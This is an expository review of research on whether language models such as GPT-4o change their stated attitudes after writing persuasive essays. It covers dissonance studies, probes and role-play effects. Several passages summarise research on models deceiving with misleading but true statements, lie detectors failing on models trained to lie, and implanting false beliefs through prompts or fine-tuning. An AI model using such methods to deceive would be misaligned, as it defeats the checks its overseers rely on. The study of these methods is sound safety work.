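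The gap between the chosen and rejected pairs grew by 2.33 ranks among the patients and 1.98 among the controls. Prints from another set, which involved no such choice, barely changed rank. Later, the researchers asked everyone which prints they had chosen. Controls correctly labelled 91 percent of the relevant prints they recognised as chosen or rejected, while patients correctly labelled 44 percent, no better than guessing. Lieberman and colleagues concluded that a choice can change preferences even if the person doesn't remember making it.

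The experiment used the free-choice design that Chen and Risen later criticised, so some of the change may be a statistical artefact. Izuma and Murayama point out that the artefact does not depend on remembering a choice, since it also appears when people have not yet made one. Comparison with other prints does not solve the problem, because participants did not choose between those prints, and so their choices could not separate the ones they liked slightly more than the ranks suggested from the ones they liked slightly less. Izuma and Murayama estimate an average effect of d = 0.26 across four studies that dealt with the artefact, compared with 0.61 in an earlier review.

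Chammat, El Karoui and colleagues (2017), in *Cognitive dissonance resolution depends on episodic memory*, repeated the test with holiday destinations and a proper control for the artefact. Their 12 patients showed a large apparent change for choices they had forgotten, but it was no larger than when the choice came after both ratings. Both patients and healthy participants showed a real change only for choices they remembered. But the patients had milder amnesia than those in the 2001 study, and people may remember the choices they cared about most, which may also affect them most. The 2017 study is better evidence because of its control, but it doesn't fully settle whether forgetting a choice removes its effect.

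Both experiments involve choices, and Chammat and colleagues note that the role of memory in essay experiments still needs study. Evidence on how long the change lasts is also weak. Izuma and Murayama discuss a follow-up in which people rated items again about three years after choosing between them. It did not report a significant difference from its control condition at that point, and the control choices were made three years later than the others, which makes the two conditions hard to compare. In the large replication by Vaidis and colleagues, participants gave their opinion in the same session as the essay, so the results don't show whether the 0.26 difference would have lasted a week.

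### Waiting a week or undoing the event

One could defend the fresh-context test by comparing deleting the essay to waiting a week before asking a person again. In both cases, the essay is no longer in front of whoever gives the rating. If the opinion has returned to what it was before the essay, the effect was temporary.

But a week later, the person is still the one who wrote the essay. They may have forgotten its arguments but remember which side they took, or have repeated one of the arguments to a friend. If Lieberman and colleagues are right, the person may even have a new preference without knowing where it came from. It is worth asking again because their rating might or might not have returned to normal.

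With a model, no question could reveal a difference. Take two fresh contexts, opened after a pro-Putin essay and an anti-Putin essay. Every possible question has the same answer probabilities in both, including "What did you write last time?" Two people who had written those essays would differ in many ways after a week, even if their ratings of Putin happened to match. Deleting the essay is therefore much more like undoing the event, at least for the model. (The user may still have a copy of the essay, and can bring back its influence by pasting it in.)

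The research on amnesia does not make a fresh context comparable to waiting. If preferences can change without a memory of the choice, something else in the brain must preserve the change, and a fresh context has no equivalent. If the change depends on remembering, as Chammat and colleagues argue, a person who has forgotten a choice may give the same ratings as before. But even the patients in the 2001 study had experienced the event they could no longer recall, which is not true of a model in a fresh context.

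A long session with compaction is a closer match to a week in a person's life. The model would write the essay, work on unrelated tasks until a summary had replaced the early text, and then rate Putin. The essay's wording would be gone, but the summary might keep some record of it. The researcher could repeat the question after each further summary to see whether the shift fades. The result would apply to the whole product, including its memory system, because the same weights could show no lasting shift with one memory system and a shift larger than the essay's original effect with another.

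## What internal probes show when ratings shift

Researchers who distrust a model's ratings can also use an *internal probe* while the essay is still in the context window. A probe is a simple classifier that reads a property from the model's *activations*, the numbers the model calculates as it processes a text. Gilg and colleagues used one to predict preferences between tasks, but most probes read whether the model represents a statement as true. Researchers hope such a probe shows what the model holds true, even when its answers differ. If a model's rating of Putin rose after an essay, a change in the probe's reading would suggest that the model's view had changed, while an unchanged reading would suggest that only its answer had.

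Probes are hard to interpret in practice because they often pick up something other than truth, and their readings can change with the conversation as much as the model's answers do.

### Training and reading a probe

Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, describe the usual method:

1. Collect statements that are clearly true or clearly false, such as "Tripoli is a city in Libya" and "Rome is the name of a country".
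2. Run each one through the model and save the activations for its last word. A model processes text in dozens of successive layers, and the researcher picks one, often in the middle or later part. The last word is a sensible choice because its activations can draw on everything before it.
3. Fit the probe. Like the preference probe, it calculates w·a + b from the activations a, but a function σ then squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1, so that p = σ(w·a + b). Adjust w and b until p is close to 1 for the true statements and close to 0 for the false ones.
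4. Test the probe on subjects that were not in the training data.

To measure the model's view of a new statement, the researcher runs the statement through the model and calculates p from the activations. The probe uses only the activations, not the words, and training the probe does not change the model.

Levinstein and Herrmann rebuilt an earlier probe of this kind for LLaMA 30B, a 2023 model. After training only on other subjects, the probe classified 81 to 83 percent of a set of scientific statements correctly, depending on the layer. When they negated the statements, as in "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", accuracy fell to between 37 and 41 percent, which is worse than guessing. Training the probe on the original scientific statements and on negated statements about companies raised accuracy on the negated scientific statements to only 53 to 60 percent. The probe was evidently detecting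 some property that correlates with truth in simple positive sentences but not in other sentences.

Another method does without labels. The researcher takes a statement x⁺ and its negation x⁻, and looks for a probe that makes this quantity small:

(1 − p(x⁺) − p(x⁻))² + min{p(x⁺), p(x⁻)}²

The first term requires the probabilities of a statement and its opposite to add up to 1. The second stops the probe from assigning 0.5 to every statement. When Levinstein and Herrmann tried this, the probes satisfied both requirements but classified only 50 to 57 percent of statements correctly, mostly because they had learned to detect the word "not". Many properties other than truth also meet the requirements. The probability that a statement is true and commonly believed, for example, always adds up to 1 with the probability that it is false or not commonly believed.

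Later researchers trained probes on negated statements from the start, which largely solves that problem. Two of Levinstein and Herrmann's other objections are harder to meet. One is that training requires statements with undisputed labels, so a probe could track "true and easily verified online" or "accepted by scientists" instead of truth and still pass every test. They give "Barry Bonds is the best baseball player of all time" as one example of a statement that nobody can label, and "Putin is a good leader" has the same problem.

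Their other objection is that information in the activations may not be what the model believes. They imagine a man who forecasts share prices by asking his uncle, who is always wrong, and predicting the opposite. The forecasts are accurate and depend entirely on what the uncle says, but the uncle doesn't believe them or use them when he buys shares. A probe could similarly extract information that the model never uses. In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024), the same two philosophers list use as one of four criteria for a belief-like representation, along with accuracy, coherence and uniformity. They regard whether models have beliefs as largely an empirical question.

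### Truth, or the answer the situation calls for

A chat model usually gives true answers because its training rewarded them. The true answer therefore tends to be the expected one, and a probe can easily confuse the two. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) separates them by asking questions such as "What is 7 + 6?" with an instruction to answer in square brackets. It then tests the probe on "(13)", which is correct but breaks the instruction, against "[11]", which is wrong but follows it.

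AUROC is the probability that a probe scores a randomly chosen true answer above a randomly chosen false one, so guessing gives 0.5. On Llama 3.3 70B, all but one of the earlier probes tested had an AUROC below 0.4, and most were below 0.2. The exception reached 0.956 but ranked the answers completely backwards on another test. Most of these probes were therefore detecting something closer to whether an answer follows the instruction than whether it is true.

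The same team tried the probes on a model playing characters with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. They inserted both the character's false answer and the correct answer after the same description, so that the description could not reveal the label. One probe, which adds the question "Did you lie?" after each answer, had scored 0.901 when each answer followed the description that had produced it, but scored 0.328 in this test.

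Von Klinski and colleagues then trained a new probe that included cases in which the model was told to answer wrongly. It scored 0.976 on the same test, and at least 0.9 on two other models. A one-line description can make a model say that the earth is flat while a well-trained probe still ranks the correct answer as true. However, they tested only single questions, so the result may not hold for an assigned essay, which puts several hundred words on one subject into the context window.

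### A reading that inverted during a conversation

The most relevant evidence on longer contexts comes from Google DeepMind. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, mainly studied Gemma 3 27B, a model whose activations anyone can inspect. They wrote yes/no questions, balanced so that "yes" was correct as often as "no". Some were about general facts, such as whether sound can travel through the vacuum of space. Others concerned the subject of a particular conversation, such as "Do you experience qualia?" (Qualia are subjective conscious experiences.)

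For each question, they inserted "Yes" as the model's answer and saved the activations for that word, then did the same with "No". The probe therefore gives a reading for both answers, including the one the model would not have chosen. They summarised the readings in a margin score:

margin = Σ [φ(q, a⁺) − φ(q, a⁻)]

Here q is a question, a⁺ is its factual answer, a⁻ is the other answer, and φ is the probe's score before σ converts it to a probability. In an invented example, if the factual answer scores 2 and the other answer scores −1.5, the question adds 3.5 to the margin. If a conversation changes the scores to −1 and 0.5, the question adds −1.5 instead. A negative total means that the probe generally gives the wrong answers higher factuality scores than the right ones.

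They trained their first probe without any earlier conversation, and a short prompt was enough to reverse its results. When they told the model that it was opposite day and added two examples of reversed answers, such as the claim that all Fortune 500 companies are based in Antarctica, the margin for general facts turned negative. The probe may only have been detecting which answer was expected, so they trained a new one on the general questions both with and without the opposite-day prompt. They kept the labels the same in both cases, which forced the probe to find a direction in the activations that follows the facts even when the expected answer is wrong.

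The model then received two role-play conversations from other sources, as if it had taken part in them. In one, an AI discusses its own consciousness. In the other, an AI describes the spiritual power of chakras and ends up calling itself a god. In both cases, the improved probe's margin for questions on the conversation's subject became negative, while its margin for general facts stayed roughly the same.

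The model's own answers changed in a similar way. The figures below are the percentages of questions it answered factually, not the accuracy of the probe:

| Subject of the questions | No earlier conversation | After the consciousness conversation | After the chakra conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| The model's identity | 90.0% | 86.7% | 63.3% |
| Consciousness | 86.4% | 36.4% | Not reported |
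| Chakras | 77.8% | Not reported | 0% |

The labels for the consciousness questions are disputable because they mark the denial of conscious experience as the factual answer. The chakra conversation mostly avoids this problem and produced an even larger change.

Lampinen and colleagues varied the conversations to find out what the inversion depends on. When Gemma 3 wrote its own replies in the consciousness conversation instead of replaying someone else's, the readings changed in much the same way. In another test, two copies of a model argued opposite sides of whether they were conscious, and the readings swung back and forth with each change of speaker. Lampinen and colleagues think the activations reflect the role the model is playing at that moment. This seems more plausible than the model's beliefs reversing with every message.

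They also added a final exchange to the chakra conversation. In it, the user says the model has been under evaluation and asks it to review its replies, and the model criticises them. This moved the readings on chakras much of the way back, but not far enough to make the margin positive. Unexpectedly, the margin for general facts also shrank, although the model still answered 94.8 percent of those questions correctly, so a probe's reading can also change when the answers do not.

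The effect was weaker in the 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 and almost absent in the 4-billion-parameter version, the smallest tested. The researchers used only a few conversations because each needs its own set of questions. They measured activations after inserting an answer, so they could not check whether those activations influence what the model says.

### Is an assigned essay more like the conversation or the story?

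Lampinen and colleagues also tested fiction, using exchanges in which a user asked for a science-fiction story and the model's reply contained one. After a story about a civilisation living inside the sun, the readings on that subject hardly changed. After a story about a language model that shares the tested model's name and becomes conscious, they changed somewhat more, but still much less than after the conversations. So having the model produce text on a subject is not enough to invert the readings.

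The Putin essay is like the story in form, since a user asks for a piece of writing, explains what it is for, and receives it in one reply. Its content is more like that of the conversations. Unlike the story, which doesn't argue that people live in the sun, the essay makes earnest claims about a real person, and the rating questions cover the same matters.

The argument about consciousness also partly matches GPT-4o's essay task, since each speaker had an assigned side. But its probe readings came from the middle of the argument, while GPT-4o gave its ratings after the handover message had ended the essay. That timing is closer to the final exchange in the chakra conversation. Nobody seems to have used a probe after an assigned essay, but from these comparisons, my best guess is that it would show a shift between those for the stories and those for the conversations.

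Lerman's *Confident but Conflicted* (2026) is probably the nearest study. It presents models with evidence that conflicts with their answers on 12 health claims, and relates persuasion to two indicators of internal uncertainty. The models respond to evidence from someone else rather than writing an essay. Outsiders could not have probed GPT-4o in the original experiment because OpenAI has never released its weights.

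The experiment would be fairly easy to run on a downloadable model. A researcher could have the model write a pro-Putin essay, write a story that portrays Putin as admirable, or play one of his ministers in a conversation, with all three about the same length. The researcher would then need to run the probe on questions about Putin with checkable answers, such as whether Russia's economy grew between 2000 and 2008, and on general questions as a control.

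Even then, the essay might not change the probe readings, because it could praise Putin without saying anything false, for example by mentioning the growth and leaving out the repression. Berger (2026), in *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception*, found that some models can reliably deceive with statements that are misleading but not false. A truth probe could correctly classify every sentence of such an essay as true and so fail to detect its slant.

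### Why prompts move some readings and not others

Two other studies of Llama 3.3 70B reached seemingly opposite conclusions about whether a prompt can change a truth probe's reading.

In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) had the model play historical figures such as Darwin. They used a probe to compare false claims that the person would probably have accepted, such as "The luminiferous aether transmits light waves", with false claims on similar subjects that the person would have rejected. When given a detailed description of the character, the model identified itself as that person every time. The probe scored the claims the character would have accepted slightly higher than the others, but still close to other falsehoods.

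In *Believe It or Not* (2025), Slocum, Minder and colleagues tried to make a model accept 24 invented facts, for example that cakes should bake at 450°F instead of 350°F. For each fact, another model wrote 20 prompts meant to be as convincing as possible, and the researchers kept the best. With these prompts, an internal probe usually classified the invented fact as true and the real one as false. The prompts mostly failed only for the most absurd inventions, such as a new law of gravity.

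The two teams trained their probes differently, which may explain part of the disagreement, but their prompts also differed. Slocum and colleagues gave the model detailed reasons to accept one claim, while Sturgeon and colleagues told it who was speaking, or gave it up to 32 questions and answers about the person's life. The conversations used by Lampinen and colleagues likewise inverted the readings only on the subject under discussion. A context may therefore need to argue for a claim, or at least dwell on it, before the reading for that claim moves much. If that is right, an essay full of arguments about Putin is more likely to move the reading for a claim about him than the line "You are a loyal minister of Vladimir Putin".

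Slocum and colleagues wanted to know how deeply the model believed the invented facts, so besides probing it, they tested whether it used the facts in other tasks and kept to them under pressure. The prompted model did well at using them in other tasks. For example, it would use the wrong temperature when writing code for a smart oven. But although prompting had changed the probe's reading, the model often gave up the claim when asked to answer from common sense, find the error in a text, or defend the claim over four turns against another model.

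Slocum and colleagues got better results by fine-tuning the model on 40,000 generated documents that treated an invented fact as true, mixed with an equal number of ordinary web pages. The model then usually kept to the claim under the same challenges, unless the claim was absurd. In a stricter test on a smaller model, they trained probes to tell invented facts from real ones. These probes still identified most of the invented facts, but not the most plausible ones that the model had learned from documents. Slocum and colleagues caution that a detectable difference doesn't prove the model disbelieves a fact, because a probe could be detecting quirks of style in the generated documents instead.

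Sturgeon and colleagues also combined probes with challenges. They inserted a false claim into the conversation as the model's own statement, then asked, "Are you sure? Many experts disagree." When the claim was one its character would have accepted, a model they had fine-tuned on 300 in-character answers defended it only 14 percent of the time. A longer form of character training raised this rate to 62 percent and moved the probe's reading about an eighth of the way from false to true. The models fine-tuned on in-character answers were more likely to defend claims with higher probe readings, but the correlation was weak (r = 0.21).

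Similar challenges would add more to the Putin experiment than a probe alone. If GPT-4o's higher rating had disappeared after one sceptical question while a control rating held, the shift would look shallow even if a probe had also detected it.

### The essay as evidence about who is speaking

These studies don't explain why some text in a context window changes a model's answers and activations so much. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2025) treats the context as evidence. In this account, a model has learned many *latent concepts*, such as personalities, and the context changes how much weight each one gets. The paper calls this weight a belief, but infers it from the model's answers, not from a truth probe.

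For a concept c and its alternative c′, their model is

log [p(c | x) / p(c′ | x)] = b + γN^(1−α) + a·m

The constant b reflects how likely the concept is with no context, N is the number of examples in the context window, and γ and α determine how quickly the examples' influence builds up. The last term covers *steering*, in which a researcher adds a direction to the activations with strength m. This term is zero in an ordinary conversation.

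Suppose, with invented numbers, that b = −4, γ = 1 and α = 0.5. Four examples give log-odds of −4 + 2 = −2, so the concept has a weight of 12 percent. With 16 examples the weight is 50 percent, and with 36 it is 88 percent. The weight rises slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again. Bigelow and colleagues found this S-shape when they gave Llama 3.1 8B up to 128 answers typical of a narcissist, a psychopath or another unusual personality, and asked what else it would say. Their formula's predictions correlated with the probabilities in held-out data at r = 0.98.

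This gives a natural reading of the in-context shift. An essay is evidence that the speaker thinks well of Putin, and deleting it returns the log-odds to b. This reading also explains sudden changes after a long conversation that had little effect at first.

However, the simplest version of the theory does not fit the Putin ratings. Suppose that after the essay GPT-4o answered as Putin's advocate 30 percent of the time and as its usual self otherwise. If the advocate's ratings averaged 6.55, the level Claude 3.5 attributed to the essays' writers, and the usual self's averaged 3.91, the overall average would be 4.70, almost exactly GPT-4o's actual 4.71. But the ratings would fall into two clusters, with a standard deviation of at least 1.2, whereas the actual standard deviation was about 0.45. GPT-4o must have given mostly moderate ratings, as if the essay had made it mildly more favourable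 to Putin in nearly every conversation. The theory allows for speakers between the advocate and the usual self, but Bigelow and colleagues tested only pairs of alternatives, and an essay does not divide neatly into N examples.

### What agreement between the rating and the probe would mean

If a researcher reran the Putin experiment on a downloadable model and both the rating and the probe's reading rose after a pro-Putin essay, the two increases would not be independent evidence of a change of attitude. Both depend on the same essay, and the model calculates its answer from the activations. Their agreement would show that the essay affects more than the final choice of words, but not that the shift would last.

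The reading could have risen for two reasons. The probe might still measure what it did before, and the model might now represent certain claims about Putin as true. Or the probe might now measure something else. If it was trained without any earlier text, the same direction in the activations may not represent truth after 600 words of advocacy. It could instead represent something like "fits what this speaker has been arguing", which coincided with truth in the training data because the speaker was always the helpful assistant.

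Lampinen and colleagues found that the probe still sorted general facts correctly after the role-play conversations, so its direction had kept at least some of its meaning. But in a separate steering experiment, a direction that made the model more likely to answer "yes" in an empty context made it more likely to answer "no" to questions about chakras after the chakra conversation. On the consciousness questions, steering had a similar effect before and after the conversation. A direction that has been checked on one subject may therefore behave differently on another.

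A researcher can reduce the doubt by training a second probe with the essay in the context window, using facts unrelated to Putin, and comparing it with the first. Sturgeon and colleagues did something similar for models whose weights they changed. After training that made a model broadly harmful, the new truth direction had a cosine similarity of only about 0.58 with the old one, where 1 means the same direction. They therefore measured each model with its own probe. The harmful training raised the readings for falsehoods that deny or excuse historical atrocities by 0.28, on a scale where 0 is the average false statement and 1 the average true one. Such a shift can persist in a fresh context because the weights changed.

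A rating that moves while the probe's reading stays the same is also ambiguous. The model might be playing a part while still representing the facts correctly, as the flat-earther did in the tests by von Klinski and colleagues, or the probe might be insensitive to whatever changed. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) tested several kinds of lie detector on models they had trained to say the opposite of what the models believe. Every detector that relied on activations or answer probabilities did much worse on these models than on models that were only instructed to lie. They conclude that current detectors cannot support high-confidence claims about what a model believes.

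### Truth is not the same as liking

Almost all of these probes are built to detect whether a statement is true, but an attitude is an evaluation. Two people can agree on every fact about Putin's economic record and the war in Ukraine and still disagree about whether to admire him. A truth probe can produce a number for the statement "Putin is a good leader", but it was trained only on statements about matters of fact, so it is unclear what the number means.

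Lampinen and colleagues came a little closer to measuring attitudes with an ethics probe, which they trained on yes/no questions about right and wrong. Its readings also inverted on opposite day. But they did not test it in the longer conversations, and judging an act wrong differs from disliking a person.

In *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models* (2023), Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues showed that one direction captures much of whether a text is positive or negative, and that removing it makes models considerably worse at classifying film reviews. A probe using this direction would very likely give a positive reading after a flattering essay, simply because the text is flattering. A model has to register an essay's tone even to summarise it neutrally.

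Political probes have a similar limitation. Kim, Evans and Schein (2025), in *Linear Representations of Political Perspective Emerge in Large Language Models*, asked models to write as various members of the US Congress. Probes of the models' activations could predict how liberal or conservative each politician was, and the same probes also worked for the slant of news outlets. These probes measured the viewpoint a model was instructed to express, so after an assigned essay they would measure the viewpoint the researcher had asked for.

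The preference probe by Gilg and colleagues is the best candidate, but it would need adapting from tasks to people. One way would be to train it on choices between pairs of politicians, leaving Putin out, and then read it at his name in the rating question. A useful control would be to have the model proofread a favourable essay pasted in by the user. If the reading rose just as much after proofreading, it might reflect only the presence of praise.

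Psychologists have a rough equivalent of the probe. Besides asking people for their *explicit* attitudes, they can infer *implicit* ones from how quickly people sort words or pictures into categories. In *On the Propositional Nature of Cognitive Consistency* (2004), Gawronski and Strack had people write essays against their own views. When people felt little pressure to write the essay, their explicit attitudes moved toward it, but their implicit attitudes did not. Gawronski and Strack argued that people feel a need to be consistent only about propositions they consider true or false, and that the associations behind an implicit attitude can stay the same.

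A model whose rating changed while its preference probe did not would show the same pattern seen in people, but the explanation would have to differ. In people, the implicit measure is supposed to capture associations that were in memory before the essay. A probe reads activations, which also depend on the essay, so its output can change even when the model's stored associations do not.

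## Whether it matters that the model wrote the essay

In the Putin experiment, GPT-4o wrote the essays that moved its ratings. If the ratings had moved just as far when a user pasted in the same 600 words, cognitive dissonance would be a poor explanation of the shift, because it is a theory about how people deal with their own behaviour. In 2025, Lehr and colleagues and Cummins and colleagues argued about whether it matters that the model wrote the essay, but part of the answer follows from how a language model works.

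### Identical text, identical probabilities

Let c again be all the text in the context window other than the rating question x, including the markers, normally hidden from users, that show where each speaker's turn begins. The model's weights determine the answer probabilities p(y | x, c). If two context windows contain the same sequence of tokens, the same model gives each rating the same probability in both, whether the model wrote the essay, another model wrote it, or a researcher typed it into the model's turn.

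The software stores the same intermediate results whether the model wrote the essay or is reading it for the first time, because the results for each word depend only on that word and the text before it. The random draw of each word also leaves no trace except the word itself.

There are some minor exceptions. Software can sometimes split a word into tokens in more than one way, so pasted text may have slightly different tokens from the text the model produced, even if the two look the same on screen. Rounding can also differ slightly between servers. If a product runs several versions of a model, as Lehr and colleagues suspected of ChatGPT, the version that writes the most flattering essays might also happen to rate Putin highest.

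Hidden reasoning is a more serious complication. Many newer models write private reasoning before they reply, and the software often removes it before the next message. While working on a pro-Putin essay, for example, a model might reason that the request is one-sided but harmless. If the software then deletes this reasoning, the reasoning can influence a later rating only through the essay, and an identical essay by someone else would have the same effect. If the software keeps the reasoning, the context window contains both the essay and the reasoning, whereas pasting in the essay would supply only the essay.

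Some models reason before writing the essay, and software then deletes the reasoning, which creates an intermediate case. The model calculated its stored results for the essay while the reasoning was still in the context window, so the software should calculate them again after the deletion. If it reused the old results to save time, the reasoning could still affect the answers, and two windows with identical text could give different probabilities. GPT-4o does not produce hidden reasoning of this kind, so the Putin experiment avoids the problem.

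Authorship can therefore affect a rating only through features of the text, such as the marker that opens the assistant's turn, the user's request, and phrases like "your essay". Style may be another, because a model's own essay consists mostly of words it gave a fairly high probability, while someone else's may contain many it gave a low probability. Researchers can copy, change or remove all of these features. Some may matter very little, since Gemma 3's probe readings changed in much the same way whether it had produced its side of a conversation or was replaying someone else's.

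Writing an essay leaves a person with more than the text. A student who has just argued for higher tuition fees may remember the effort, the arguments they left out, and how uncomfortable it felt. A student who has only read the same essay has none of these memories. It therefore makes sense to ask what writing adds to reading for a person, while the corresponding question for a model is which signs of authorship affect its answers, and by how much.

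### An essay by choice or by command

In their second study, Lehr and colleagues compared essays that GPT-4o had nominally chosen with essays it had to write. They registered their plan on 21 October 2024 and collected 900 conversations by 1 November, 150 in each of six groups. Three groups received the requests from the first study, which offered a nominal choice. The other three received an order, such as "you must write a pro-Putin essay", followed by "I insist". Everything after the essay was the same. The average combined scores were:

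| Essay | Command | Nominal choice |
|---|---|---|
| Pro-Putin | 0.846 | 1.241 |
| Normal distribution (control) | −0.100 | 0.005 |
| Anti-Putin | −0.913 | −1.081 |

The essays moved the ratings whether or not GPT-4o had a nominal choice, but moved them more when it did. The difference between chosen and commanded essays was larger on the pro-Putin side (Cohen's d = 0.98) than on the anti-Putin side (d = 0.25).

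These two figures make the effect of choice look more lopsided than it was, because the score was also 0.105 higher with the choice wording in the control conversations. This general rise adds to the difference between the pro-Putin groups and hides part of the difference between the anti-Putin groups. Relative to the matching control group, the shift rose from 0.946 under command to 1.236 under choice after pro-Putin essays, and from 0.813 to 1.086 after anti-Putin essays. The increases of 0.290 (P < 0.001) and 0.273 (P = 0.005) are statistically significant and almost equal, and each is about a third of the shift under command. If the combined score converts to scale points roughly as it did in the first study, choice added a little over 0.2 points to the change in the leadership rating.

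Lehr and colleagues had predicted that choice would make no difference to a machine. They argue that if GPT-4o were only continuing in the tone of the earlier text, the shift "would be agnostic to the introduction of choice or agency". They therefore conclude that GPT-4o has developed something that functions like a human sense of self, although they don't think this makes it conscious. They also accept that an ordinary context effect may explain the shift under command. (The human side of the comparison is now weaker, since the large replication by Vaidis and colleagues found no detectable effect of choice.)

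Another possibility was that GPT-4o wrote better essays when it had a choice, and that better essays had more influence on its ratings. To check this, the team had Claude 3.5 rate all 600 essays about Putin on how highly the author seemed to think of him, how positive and clear the essay was, and how satisfying its argument was. Adjusting for these ratings did not noticeably reduce the effect of choice.

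This makes a large difference in quality unlikely. But the essays still differed between the two conditions, and four ratings can't measure everything that might affect a later answer. Claude's ratings of the pro-Putin authors were also close to the top of the scale, which left little room for higher ones.

### Two requests, two texts

The argument from choice assumes that a mere context effect could not depend on choice. But the offer of a choice reached GPT-4o only as words in its context window, and the two requests differ in several ways:

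| Nominal choice | Command |
|---|---|
| The model can "freely choose" a side | The model "must" take a named side |
| The researchers explain that they have enough essays of the other kind | They give no reason for wanting this side |
| The final instruction asks for a case that Putin is "either a good or a bad leader" | The final instruction names the side again |
| The tone is polite throughout | The request ends with "I insist" |

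Any of these differences could have affected the ratings. For instance, "I insist" might make a model more guarded in whatever it writes next. Ratings of Putin in the control conversations hint at this, because they were slightly lower (by 0.105) after the harsher wording, even though neither request mentioned him. But that difference could easily be due to chance (P is about 0.08, calculated from the published means and standard deviations).

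Even if choice itself made the difference, a model that only predicts text could well respond to it. In the writing that models learn from, people who praise a politician voluntarily usually like him, while people who are ordered to praise him may not. The same essay is therefore better evidence of its author's opinion after "you can freely choose" than after "you must", and a good text predictor should reflect that. The effect would fit the account by Bigelow and colleagues, in which the context shifts weight between possible speakers. It also resembles Bem's account of how people infer their attitudes from their own free choices.

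The choice effect is therefore evidence against the simplest context explanation, in which only the tone of the earlier text matters. Simple agreement with the user doesn't explain the effect either. A user who insists on a pro-Putin essay seems more likely to admire Putin than one who needs it to balance a collection, so a model that matched the user's opinion should have shifted more after the command. However, the effect does not distinguish a sense of self from skilful prediction of what someone who had chosen freely would say next.

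A researcher could find out which words matter by changing them one at a time. In another useful condition, the user would politely explain that a coin toss came up pro-Putin and ask for an essay on that side, which removes the choice but keeps the friendly tone. If the shift were as small as after a command, choice would be the likely cause of the difference. If it were as large as after an offer of choice, the tone of the command would be the more likely cause.

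### The letter and the reply

Cummins and colleagues, psychologists at the University of Bern, published their objection as a letter in August 2025. They point out that everything a model does depends on the text in its context window, so the window is a fact about how the model works and not a rival hypothesis. This is right, but it also limits their criticism. If every effect works through the context window, the fact that this one does is no evidence against a functional counterpart of self-consistency. The same shift could be described in terms of both the context window and that counterpart, just as a person's change of mind can be described in terms of both neurons and reasons.

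They argue that the dissonance interpretation requires GPT-4o to distinguish text it wrote from text the user supplied, and that GPT-4o does not make this distinction. To test this, they repeated the first Putin study three times, varying which side the essay took and whether the model wrote it or the user provided it. They ran the first version on the chat website and the second through the API. In the third, they gave the model all the messages and the essay as a single block of text, with tags attributing the essay to the model or the user. The ratings followed the essay's side in every condition, even when the model had written none of the text.

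The model's attitude can therefore shift without it writing an essay. The API results also make it less likely that the shift depends on the ChatGPT website's hidden instructions.

Cummins and colleagues go further, however, and conclude that the shift occurs independently of the author. An effect in both conditions is not enough to show that. If m(v, a) is the average rating after an essay on side v by author a, the effect of authorship on the shift is

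A = [m(pro, model) − m(anti, model)] − [m(pro, user) − m(anti, user)].

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the gap between pro-Putin and anti-Putin essays is 1.5 points when the model wrote them and 0.7 points when the user provided them. Both gaps could be clearly above zero, and A, the difference between them, would be 0.8 points. Cummins and colleagues show their averages as bars with 95 percent confidence intervals but do not give an estimate of A.

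Even an A of zero would be hard to interpret. A user who pastes in a pro-Putin essay may well agree with it, so moving the essay into the user's message also changes what the model can infer about the user's views. The model might change its rating to be consistent with an essay it wrote, but to agree with the user when the user supplied the essay, and these two effects could be the same size.

The letter has a larger gap, because its experiments did not vary choice. They therefore don't test the result on which Lehr and colleagues base their main conclusion. Cummins and colleagues reply to it with a general point, that small and apparently arbitrary changes to a prompt can strongly affect a model's output. That is a good reason for caution when two requests differ in so many ways. But an arbitrary effect could as easily have made the shift smaller, and the actual effect went the way dissonance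 theory predicts for both kinds of essay. (These are not two independent successes, since the wording changed in nearly the same way for both.)

In *Reply to Cummins et al.* (2025), Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues reject the charge of anthropomorphism because they had described GPT-4o as mimicking dissonance and had said that their results do not indicate sentience. They also present new data that they say invalidate the letter's evidence. The most direct evidence for their side would be an A clearly above zero with the same essays in both conditions, or an effect of choice that remains when the essay's text stays the same.

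### Whose answer was it?

Models distinguish their own text from the user's to some extent. Wang and Koch tested something close to this on eight models, including GPT-4o. They first measured how each model rated 78 moral dilemmas from 1 to 7. They then chose a rating to which the model had given some probability, but not the highest, and presented the dilemma again with an extra line, such as "Note that your previous answer to this question was: 3." In other versions, the line attributed the same answer to the user or to another AI assistant. They counted the rating as adopted if the model now gave it a higher probability than the rating that was originally most probable.

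| Model | Attributed to the model | Attributed to the user | Attributed to another AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 91% | 44% | 17% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 80% | 61% | 49% |
| Qwen-2.5 (7B) | 100% | 100% | 61% |
| Phi-4 (14B) | 18% | 18% | 10% |
| GPT-5.4 | 13% | 11% | 8% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 20% | 14% | 10% |
| Qwen-3.7-Max | 41% | 13% | 14% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 19% | 12% | 7% |

The lines differ by only a few words, yet GPT-4o adopted the planted rating more than five times as often when it was presented as GPT-4o's own as when it was presented as another AI's. The last five models in the table, which Wang and Koch group as newer, still adopted "their own" answers more often than another AI's, but by only 5 to 27 percentage points.

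In a parallel test, the "your previous answer" line led these five models to adopt the planted position in 12 to 42 percent of trials. When the line instead told the model to consider the position carefully, GPT-5.4 adopted it in 85 percent of trials, compared with 12 percent for the supposed memory. GPT-4o adopted it in 76 percent of trials with the instruction and 90 percent with the supposed memory. The newer models seem to give less weight to a supposed record of their own past and more to anything that reads as an instruction. If the same is true of essays, the request may matter more for these models, and their apparent authorship less.

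Wang and Koch also tested which words produced the effect. Using 20 of the dilemmas and four models, they compared lines containing both "Note that" and "your", only one of these, or neither ("An earlier response to this question was"). From the pooled results, they conclude that "your" produces the effect. The results for Qwen-3.7-Max fit this conclusion, since it adopted the planted rating in 36 percent of trials with "your" alone and in 10 percent with neither. Both phrases had little effect on GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4-mini.

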